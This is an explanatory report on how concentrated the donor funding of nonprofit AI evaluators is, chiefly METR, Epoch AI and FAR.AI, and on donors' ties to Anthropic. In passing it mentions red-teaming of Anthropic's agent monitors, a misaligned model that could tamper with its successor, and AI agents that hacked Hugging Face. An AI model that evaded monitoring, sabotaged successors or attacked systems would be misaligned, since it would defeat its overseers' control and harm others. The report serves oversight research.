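# Dependence of nonprofit AI evaluators on a few philanthropic funders

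## What are independent AI evaluators, and why do donors pay for them?

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models or reviews its claims about their safety. These companies develop the most advanced models and include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A developer usually tests its own models before release and reports the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and known risks. Readers can check very little of a system card themselves, so evaluators aim to do some of the checking for them. Several of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits funded mainly by donations, and much of the money comes from a handful of funders.

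AI developers cannot settle doubts about safety simply by publishing more, because many of the relevant facts are trade secrets or would help attackers, and interpreting them takes expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that independent experts examine the private material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on, roughly as accountants do with a company's books. It adds that most outside assessments still use only public information, and that a developer who grants deeper access can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Epoch AI helped write the paper, so it is partly the evaluators' own account of why evaluators are needed.

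### What METR does

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. It began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR described its early work with OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots, not audits. It worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share its findings outside the companies and without the access needed for a proper evaluation.

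The work has since grown. METR's *Updates* page lists pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR also attacks developers' safeguards to find their weak points, a practice called red-teaming. In one exercise, a staff member spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI.

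METR's reviews of risk reports are closer to auditing. In a risk report, a developer argues that the dangers from its models are acceptably low, and METR judges whether the evidence supports the argument. METR concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's February 2026 report did not support its argument about automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected, among other things, to Anthropic's use of a survey about how people used the model, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was less critical of the next report. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's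 early warning threshold.

Since autumn 2026, METR has also had staff inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, meaning outside evaluators with nearly the same access as a developer's employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators watch models take shape in training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and talk directly to employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this access. Until recently, they often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. But a developer may use a model internally long before release, and a misaligned model could do serious damage during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's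 monitoring covers every place the model runs, and tests of the model alone can't reveal that.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, which Anthropic cannot veto. But Anthropic can require METR to black out information in predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

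Anthropic held the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely state its overall conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of the grounds for it, which makes it more important who pays METR.

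Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners act under the authority of the state, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has there.

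OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

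### The other evaluators

Epoch AI, which remains a nonprofit, collects data on AI progress and builds tests such as FrontierMath, a measure of mathematical ability. Redwood Research works on ways to keep AI agents under control even when nobody can be sure of their intentions. OpenAI brought it in to help analyse a July 2026 incident in which AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. FAR.AI tests how well models and their safeguards withstand attacks. SecureBio focuses on biological dangers, including how a model might help someone make a pathogen. Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave.

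Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, is no longer a nonprofit. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). Demand for its research and evaluations was growing fast, and it thought a nonprofit could not meet that demand at scale. It raised money from investors and set up a team to sell monitoring tools, while philanthropic funders still pay for its governance work and some of its research. To protect its mission, it reserved some board seats for directors independent of both the company and its funders.

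### Who could pay

Developers are the obvious payers because they have the money and the most immediate use for the results. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. But Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system for funding independent evaluation exists. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company said pooled or government money would be better. A developer that pays its evaluator can replace a strict one with a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

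Governments already pay for a little of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute supports METR, and the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees advanced models, buys technical advice from METR under a small contract. Anthropic aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including through funding.

Evaluators can also earn money from customers. Apollo Research hopes to sell its monitoring tools widely, and Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists paid or contractual work for the investment firm Bridgewater Associates, several government bodies, and developers including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But customers pay for things they can use themselves. A public warning that a model is dangerous helps everyone who reads it, whether or not they paid, so hardly anyone has a commercial reason to commission one. The customers who most need evaluations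 are also often the developers themselves.

Nonprofit evaluators that turn down developers' money rely on donors to fund salaries that can compete with the developers' pay. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, explained why in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. Part of METR's job is to assess developers' arguments about the safety of their own models, and it had accepted no payment from them for running evaluations. As those arguments grew more complicated, METR needed researchers skilled enough to find their flaws. Such researchers could work for the developers instead, at salaries that Barnes called "skyrocketing".

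METR refuses payment from AI developers, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. At the time of Barnes's post, it was also open to gifts from individual employees of developers, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* page now rules out any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company.

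Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, the largest grantmaker in AI safety, argued in an interview that governments move too slowly to build guardrails for AI in time, and that companies should not be left to regulate themselves (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, but they have struggled to keep staff. Donors can pay for the expertise now, as a public good, and regulators can later hire the people who have it. Berger said that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy.

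One would expect the head of a large foundation to make this argument, but Apollo's history fits it. Donors supported Apollo first, and it turned to investors once it saw a market. Berger gives a good reason for donors to provide interim funding before governments are ready, but does not settle how long they should keep paying or whether it matters that there are so few donors.

### From a donor's shares to an evaluator's payroll

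Large gifts often come from company shares. The biggest fortune behind AI safety belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. They decide how much of it to give away, and their foundation, Good Ventures, holds money for donations. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, investigates possible recipients and recommends grants. Its staff find recipients mostly through their own research rather than open applications. Good Ventures pays for most of the grants they recommend.

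An evaluator's managers spend grant money on salaries and computing time, with as much freedom as the grant's terms allow. Most of the money that Epoch AI has received from Coefficient Giving is general support, which Epoch can spend as it sees fit. Other grants were for specific projects, such as a public tracker of data centres or improvements to FrontierMath. Earmarking a grant gives the funder a say in which project is funded as well as who receives the money.

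Some donors use a donor-advised fund instead of a foundation. The donor irrevocably gives assets, often shares, to a charity that holds them in an account, and then recommends grants from that account over time. The charity owns the assets and formally makes each grant, but it nearly always follows the donor's recommendation. Epoch AI labels a 2025 gift from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a donation of this kind. METR's rule mentions gifts made at an employee's direction because a payment from a donor-advised fund comes from the charity, even when a developer's employee recommended the grant.

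Tallinn is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund invites applications, a group of recommenders assesses them, and the donor then makes the grants. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* reproduces the record of one such grant, from Tallinn to METR in 2025. The total of $548,000 included matching money, which depends on what other donors give.

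A pooled fund gathers money from several donors and chooses the recipients for them. Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give, but it also runs pooled funds, and METR has received money from these funds. Pooled funding makes an evaluator less vulnerable if any single donor loses interest, but it also lets a few grantmakers make decisions that many people would otherwise make.

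The Audacious Project, based at the conference organisation TED, selects ambitious projects and brings donors together to finance them. It gave METR its first funding on an institutional scale, announced in October 2024. METR's other named supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, is not among them, even though METR is the field's most prominent evaluator. Redwood and Epoch, by contrast, have both taken large grants from Coefficient.

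### Four worries about donor funding

Donors may share the developers' financial interests, because some own shares in the companies being tested or owe their wealth to such shares. Funders may also decide which risks anyone studies, since evaluators can seldom do work that nobody will pay for. Funders and evaluators may share an ideology and therefore overlook the same things. Many of them came to the subject through effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. An evaluator that relies on one or two large funders may also collapse if one of them leaves.

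## How concentrated is the money?

All four worries are greater for an evaluator with few donors, because offending a single large donor puts more of its funding at risk than offending one of fifty small ones. It also matters whether the same donor funds many evaluators, which can happen even if none of them depends completely on that donor.

### Who funds the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, maps the funding behind all 519 evaluations that developers mention in 75 public system cards. It links each evaluation to the organisation that carried it out, and each organisation to its funders, using disclosures from evaluators and funders.

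Developers carried out 68% of the evaluations themselves (about 353), leaving about 166 for everyone else. The study calls the visible third-party layer thin. The same evaluators appear in different developers' system cards, and some have received money from developers whose models they helped evaluate. Brundage and colleagues likewise count only a small number of specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security company Irregular, plus a few government agencies. Only a few developers take part, and they do so voluntarily.

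The same funders also recur across evaluators, and much of the money comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some overlap would occur by chance. If ten evaluators each drew two funders at random from a pool of ten, the average funder would support two evaluators, but it would be normal for one funder to support four and another none. A funder with four grantees is therefore weak evidence of concentration by itself. The ICML study compared the actual funding pattern with random allocation and found significantly more concentration than chance could explain.

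That result rules out chance, but the overlap could still have a fairly innocent explanation. A foundation that funds AI safety will probably support several evaluators because there are few to choose from. The test shows that evaluators share funders to an unusual degree, but not that the funders coordinate or influence anyone's findings. It also does not show that one philanthropy dominates, since the recurring sources include companies and governments.

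The map also contains only what evaluators and funders disclose. Undisclosed grants could make the true picture less concentrated than the map if they come from funders not on it, or more concentrated if they come from funders already on it. System cards are also selective, because developers decide which tests to cite in them. The 68% is the developers' share of tests, and it counts a quick benchmark run the same as several weeks of expert probing, so their share of the effort or the cost could be quite different.

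### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of an evaluator's dependence is the largest funder's share of its income. This ignores everyone else, so economists often use a concentration index, also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If the funders' shares of income are s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, the index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

An evaluator with a single funder has an index of 1. With four equal funders, the index is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Squaring the shares gives large funders much more weight than small ones. The index is also the probability that two dollars picked at random from the evaluator's income came from the same funder.

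Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of funders:

N = 1 / H

An evaluator with four equal funders has an effective number of funders of 4. If one of the four supplies 85% of the money and the others 5% each, the index rises to 0.73 and the effective number falls to about 1.4, so the evaluator's finances are closer to those of an organisation with one donor.

Economists can calculate the same figures for a whole field by first combining all the evaluators' income. Funding can become more concentrated across the field even as each evaluator's own funding becomes less concentrated. If ten evaluators of equal size each have a different sole donor, every evaluator has an index of 1, while the field has an index of 0.1, or ten effective funders. If each evaluator instead gets half its income from the same large foundation and the other half from its own donor, each has two effective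 funders. The foundation then supplies half of the field's money and the ten other donors supply 5% each, so the field's index rises to 0.275, or about 3.6 effective funders. If the foundation stopped funding evaluators, all ten would lose half their income at the same time.

### Epoch AI's donors

Epoch AI publishes unusually complete figures, listing every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and, in all but one case, its amount. The itemised gifts came to $50.1 million between June 2022 and October 2026.

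| Donor | Itemised gifts | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% | 0.9136 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% | 0.0002 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% | 0.0001 |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% | 0.0001 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% | under 0.0001 |
| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% | under 0.0001 |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% | under 0.0001 |
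| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% | under 0.0001 |
| **Total** | **$50,056,707** | **100%** | **0.914** |

Epoch names eight donors with published amounts, but its concentration index is 0.91 and its effective number of funders is 1.09, so its funding is almost as concentrated as if it had a single donor. Tallinn is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so one could reasonably merge those two rows, but this hardly changes the index.

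Nearly half of the total comes from a single $22.7 million grant that Coefficient made in October 2026, but without that month's gifts Coefficient's share would still be 93%. Epoch had its widest support in 2025, when five other donors gave itemised sums, but Coefficient still supplied 86% of that year's itemised gifts. Yearly figures are rough because a grant's date shows when Epoch received the award, not how long the money has to last.

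The list omits small gifts to Epoch and gives no amount for a December 2025 donation from Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. The donation was for a pilot of a test built on open problems in mathematics. Even if it were $5 million, Coefficient's share would fall only to 87%.

Contract income could matter more. Epoch lists its clients separately and doesn't say what they paid. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes one such contract, under which OpenAI commissioned 300 mathematics questions and owns them. Contracts would need to have brought in about $46 million to push Coefficient's share of the total below half. Epoch also states that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, so even if contracts had earned almost as much as donors gave, Coefficient would still have provided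 nearly half of the total.

### METR's donors

METR's list of supporters is much longer. Besides the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK's AI Security Institute, Longview's pooled funds and the donors from Jane Street, METR thanks Schmidt Sciences, Expa.org and the Sijbrandij, Packard, LaCentra-Sumerlin and Astralis foundations. It has also received money from pooled funds at Effektiv Spenden, a German organisation that advises donors, and money recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The individuals it names include Dylan Field, co-founder of the design company Figma, and Geoff Ralston, former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

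But METR does not publish how much each of them gave, so outsiders cannot calculate its index as they can for Epoch. One donor may still provide most of the money, even if the list is long. The largest sum METR has announced came through the Audacious Project. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, the initiative raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND to test AI systems for dangerous abilities, and about $17 million of that was for METR.

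METR's total revenue in 2024 was less than the Audacious money. It was $13.6 million, 99.7% of it from contributions, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which draws on METR's tax return. METR spent $8.2 million that year, so the Audacious money alone would have covered about two years at that rate.

It is unclear whether the Audacious Project should count as one funder. Its members include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, and METR didn't say in its announcement which of them paid for Canary. Even if several did, METR could lose them all through a single decision by the Audacious Project not to back it again.

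American tax returns only partly show how concentrated a charity's funding is. Charities report their large donors to the tax authority, but the public copy of the return normally omits the names. Foundations must publish the grants they make, so a researcher can reconstruct part of a charity's income from its funders' returns. Those returns don't show gifts from individuals, and they list a gift from a donor-advised fund under the name of the charity that holds the account.

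Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a profile compiled from such returns, lists three grants to METR in 2024. They came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), METR's former parent; Founders Pledge, a charity whose members promise to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies; and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages donor-advised funds. The largest was more than $4.5 million. Grantable shows that ARC made only one grant that year, and Kindora lists it as $4,553,935. So METR's largest traceable grant in its first year of independence, a third of its revenue, was almost certainly money that ARC transferred when the two separated. The median of the three grants was $184,000, so they totaled less than $5 million. More than $8 million of METR's contributions that year came from donors whom these returns do not identify.

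These fragments set rough limits on METR's number of effective funders. According to Impala's automated summary, no source provided half or more of METR's revenue. The index can't be higher than the largest funder's share, so it was below 0.5, and METR had more than two effective funders. ARC's third of the revenue alone adds 0.11 to the index, so METR had at most nine. That range is wide, but METR's funding was clearly less concentrated than Epoch's, which had 1.09 effective funders. ARC's third was handed over rather than newly donated, so it makes METR's income look more varied than its fundraising was. A single donor could have given nearly three-quarters of the new money and still have provided less than half of the total.

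### Did METR take Open Philanthropy's money?

METR does not list Coefficient as a funder, but critics describe METR as a product of money Coefficient gave when it was called Open Philanthropy. Both accounts are largely accurate because they refer to different periods and legal entities.

Before the separation, METR was a team within ARC called ARC Evals. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $265,000 to ARC in March 2022. A second grant followed in November, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* records it as $1,250,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists no other grants to ARC, and Granted AI's summary of Good Ventures' tax returns shows the same two payments, which total $1,515,000.

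Both grants were for general support, so ARC could spend them on any of its work. By 2023 that work comprised two programmes, theoretical research and the evaluation project that became METR, although the grant descriptions mention only research on aligning AI with human interests. Open Philanthropy and ARC were also connected through Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and is listed as an officer of ARC in Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center*.

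METR's predecessor therefore belonged to an organisation that took Open Philanthropy's money. It very likely benefited from that money, but it did not depend on it. ARC had revenue of $10 million in 2023, and Cause IQ's figures show larger grants from two other sources. Founders Pledge gave $1,846,000 specifically for the ARC Evals team, and Effective Ventures Foundation USA, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, gave $1.5 million to ARC as a whole. Tallinn had given ARC $2.18 million, according to the incomplete tally in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*. Longview recommended a further $220,000 for the evaluation team in 2023, according to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities.

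Some of Open Philanthropy's money may have reached METR through ARC in the 2024 handover. Even if ARC had passed on every dollar, the money would have made up about 11% of METR's revenue that year. The true share must be lower because ARC had been spending heavily before the handover.

Since METR became independent, the only large sum that anyone has linked to Coefficient is an indirect one. Gyges writes that METR had mostly cut its tie with Coefficient, but that its recent funding included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient funded. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof. Coefficient does fund AI security research at RAND, but METR's list of supporters doesn't mention a RAND programme, so the claim rests on Gyges's account for now. If it is right, METR has received several times more of Coefficient's money through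 RAND than ARC ever received directly, and METR's list of supporters doesn't show this.

The essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* criticises the field's finances in general but is more favourable to METR. It puts the grants to METR's predecessor at about $1.5 million, consistent with the grant records, and presents METR as the only organisation that deliberately moved away from the dominant funder.

### FAR.AI, Apollo and others

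FAR.AI looks more like Epoch than like METR. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced the commitments it had received during 2025 and named Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among its main supporters. Most of the money came from Coefficient. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the text of a Coefficient grant of $28,675,000 over three years, dated September 2025. If the total was only slightly over $30 million, that grant made up about nine-tenths of it. Coefficient has also supported the Georgetown centre, so the two are not wholly separate sources of funding.

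The grant works out at $9.6 million a year from one funder. That is more than FAR.AI's entire 2024 spending of $8.6 million, according to Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, which summarises its tax return. FAR.AI also does some paid work for developers, but it caps that income at 10% of its revenue, according to its *We are committed to transparency*.

Apollo Research's funding is harder to measure. Before it became a company, Apollo was a project of a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives money and handles paperwork for smaller groups, and such projects do not usually file their own tax returns. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,178,700 for Apollo's general support in 2024, after an earlier grant in June 2023. Apollo has also received money indirectly from AI developers through their association, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists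 Apollo and FAR.AI among eleven recipients that shared more than $5 million. Grants like these probably account for some of the overlap between funders and tested companies that the ICML study found.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* counts about $25 million in grants to Redwood Research over the years from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Redwood's income varies too much from year to year for a single estimate of the funder's share to mean much. The same essay identifies Tallinn as the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' safety practices, so an evaluator's funding can evidently be concentrated without depending on Coefficient.

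| Evaluator | Income on record | Largest known funder | Share of that income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | $50.1M in itemised gifts, 2022–2026 | Coefficient, $47.8M | 96% | Epoch AI |
| FAR.AI | Over $30M committed in 2025 | Coefficient, $28.7M | About 90% | *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*; Longterm Wiki |
| METR | $13.6M revenue in 2024 | ARC, $4.6M (handover) | 33% | ProPublica; Kindora |
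| ARC, METR's former parent | $10.0M revenue in 2023 | Founders Pledge, $1.8M | 18% | Cause IQ |
| Apollo Research | No separate accounts | Coefficient, $2.2M in 2024 | Unknown | Open Philanthropy |
| Redwood Research | Varies sharply | Coefficient, about $25M in all | Unknown | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |
| SaferAI | Unknown | Jaan Tallinn, amount unknown | Unknown | *Who Funds the Watchdogs* |

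The rows are not strictly comparable. Epoch's figure covers more than four years of gifts, FAR.AI's covers pledges payable over several years, and METR's covers one year's actual revenue. The gap between METR and the other two is too wide to be explained by these mismatches, but small differences between rows are not meaningful.

### One funder across the field

Coefficient Giving has said that the field relies on it too much. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it described itself and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and invited other donors to correct its blind spots.

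Coefficient's published AI safety grants for 2025 add up to about $400 million. The other main philanthropic funders, including Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave roughly $150 million, an estimate based on their own announcements and some guesswork. By these figures, Coefficient supplied over 70% of the money, and the effective number of funders was slightly below two. The combined total of $550 million could easily be too low. Coefficient estimated that philanthropic spending on climate change, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about twenty times what AI safety received in 2024, which implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety. If the 2025 total was $750 million, Coefficient's share would be slightly over half.

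*Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient's share lower, at 30 to 40% of all tracked funding since 2017, based on $336 million in grants. The essay later gives the same $336 million as Coefficient's total for all causes since 2011. Both can't be right, and $336 million is less than Coefficient now gives to AI safety in a single year, so the higher estimates are more credible for the present. All of these figures cover AI safety as a whole, not just evaluation, and exclude spending by governments and on developers' own safety teams.

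The names of the funders may make the field look more varied than it is. Coefficient advises more than twenty other large donors on AI safety, suggests grants to them, and puts some in touch with pooled funds such as Longview's. If a donor follows Coefficient's advice on a grant, the evaluator gains another funder, but Coefficient's grantmakers still chose the evaluator. Coefficient regards Longview as an independent source of judgement, and the donors it advises are free to disagree, so not all of this money should be counted as Coefficient's. Still, an index based on who provides the money will understate how concentrated the decisions are.

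Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want no single source to provide more than a minority of their income. Coefficient points out that this can double the value of other donors' gifts. If an evaluator accepts one dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere, a new gift of $1 million allows it to accept another $1 million from Good Ventures. The rule reduces concentration within the evaluator but does much less to reduce it across the field, because Good Ventures' spending grows along with other donors', as in the example of the ten evaluators with a common foundation.

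*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) studies the field using the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman mapped the connections between its members, AI companies, wealthy donors and effective altruism charities, and concluded that most of the twelve belong to one funding ecosystem. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an older digital rights group, is among the few exceptions. Bak-Coleman describes the diagram of these connections as far from exhaustive. It also combines money with people's career moves and doesn't distinguish a donor who gave $70,000 from one who gave $22 million. The diagram helps show how many evaluators draw on the same sources, but gives little indication of how much any of them depends on one.

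METR's funding shows why both questions are necessary. METR has the broadest known funding base of any evaluator in the table, and Coefficient is not among its listed funders. But the list does include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both also support Epoch and FAR.AI.

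## Do the donors gain when the tested companies do well?

Several of the largest donors to AI evaluation invested in Anthropic when it was a new company, and their shares have since risen greatly in value. An evaluator that relies on their gifts owns no shares itself, but it may have an indirect stake in Anthropic because its income could depend on the price of its donors' shares.

### Who invested in Anthropic

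Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt also invested. All three now fund evaluators. How much of Anthropic Tallinn and Schmidt still own is not public.

According to Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025), Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. Fortune did not name the vehicle.

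Some smaller donors have ties to later investors in Anthropic. The company listed the trading firm Jane Street and Situational Awareness LP, an investment fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, among the significant investors in its 2026 Series H funding round. Individuals at Jane Street have given to METR, and Aschenbrenner has given to Epoch AI. These ties are much weaker, because a Jane Street employee's pay depends on many other trades and Aschenbrenner's gift was a tiny part of what Epoch has received.

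| Donor | Evaluators funded | Tie to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna, through Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI, FAR.AI, Redwood Research, Apollo Research | Moskovitz invested in 2021; the couple later moved a $500M stake to a nonprofit vehicle |
| Jaan Tallinn, directly and through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | METR, Epoch AI, FAR.AI, SaferAI | Led the 2021 round |
| Eric and Wendy Schmidt, through Schmidt Sciences | METR, Epoch AI, FAR.AI | Eric Schmidt invested in 2021 |
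| Individuals at Jane Street | METR | Their firm invested in 2026 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Epoch AI | His fund invested in 2026 |

Good Ventures has a second connection to Anthropic. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax returns, lists Divesh Makan as the only director besides Moskovitz and Tuna. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement of its Series F round, the investment firm ICONIQ led the round, and an ICONIQ partner of that name, presumably the same person, praised the company. ICONIQ also co-led the Series H. So one of the foundation's three directors probably works for a major Anthropic investor. The foundation has no staff and relies on Coefficient to investigate grants, so he may have no part in choosing evaluators.

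### Does Good Ventures hold $7 billion of Anthropic shares?

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), called for a congressional investigation into what he named the "Anthropic Network". He claimed that METR depends financially on more than $7 billion of Anthropic shares that Moskovitz had put into the Good Ventures Foundation. He wrote that these shares made up most of the foundation's portfolio and had risen in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later.

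Bass's figure of $7.7 billion is plausible. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion in January 2025, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). At that valuation, a $500 million stake was about 0.83% of the company. By October 2026 the latest private share price implied a value of around $1 trillion, and 0.83% of that is $8.3 billion. The true figure would be somewhat lower, because a company issues new shares each time it raises money, which reduces existing holders' percentages. The same calculation would give roughly Bass's figure for the middle of 2026.

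But the calculation depends on the date when the stake was worth $500 million, which Fortune did not give when it published the figure in November 2025. If Anthropic was already worth $180 billion on that date, the same stake would have been worth less than $3 billion at the October 2026 price. The vehicle may also have sold some of its shares since.

The foundation's tax returns can't settle the matter. The latest one ProPublica summarises covers the year to June 2024, before Bass starts counting, and the summary gives only totals, not individual investments. The foundation had $7.94 billion in total assets that June, which is close to Bass's figure, but those assets can't have been mainly the same shares, because by his own account the shares were worth only $500 million months later.

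The returns allow a rough check on whether the shares could be most of the portfolio. If the foundation had kept $7.94 billion in other assets and also held $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, the shares would make up 49% of the total, and a modest fall in the other assets would make them a majority. This assumes that the unnamed vehicle is the Good Ventures Foundation. Wealthy donors often use several charitable entities, and the transfer could have gone to another one.

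Moskovitz and Tuna probably put several billion dollars' worth of Anthropic shares, at 2026 prices, to charitable use, but no public record shows that the foundation Bass named holds them.

The claim about METR is much weaker. Bass called the foundation the overwhelming funder of the whole network and wrote that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". But METR takes no money from Anthropic and does not list Good Ventures or Coefficient as a supporter. Even if Gyges is right that some of Coefficient's money reached METR through RAND, METR would still be far from totally dependent on Coefficient.

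METR has some indirect exposure to Anthropic through Tallinn, Schmidt and the donors at Jane Street, none of whom Bass's post mentioned. His description would fit other evaluators better. Epoch gets nearly all its donations from Coefficient, which also gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith. That grant is larger than the $25 million that *Who Funds the Watchdogs* counted for Redwood's entire history, so Redwood relies on Coefficient more than the essay's figure suggests.

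### Holden Karnofsky and the grant to OpenAI

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which was then entirely a nonprofit. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. Because the money was a donation, neither Open Philanthropy nor Good Ventures received shares. Open Philanthropy did gain a say in how OpenAI was run, until Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

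Karnofsky also had family ties to the developers. He was once Dario Amodei's roommate, and he married Dario's sister Daniela. Mathews and Goldman recount that the Amodeis were among a group that left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic, where Daniela is president.

Holden Karnofsky was Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy when he became an unpaid adviser to METR. METR discloses on its page *Holden Karnofsky* that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. The page now lists him as a former adviser with no remaining affiliation. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it uses to decide what safeguards its models need.

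Karnofsky therefore helped to lead the field's largest funder, advised the field's best-known evaluator, and later shaped a developer's rules about outside review. His wife's shares gave him an interest in Anthropic's success during part of his time at Open Philanthropy, so the conflict began before he changed jobs. He has been open about it and has not claimed that it leaves his views unaffected. People who know about the conflict can discount his advice, but they can't tell how much to discount it.

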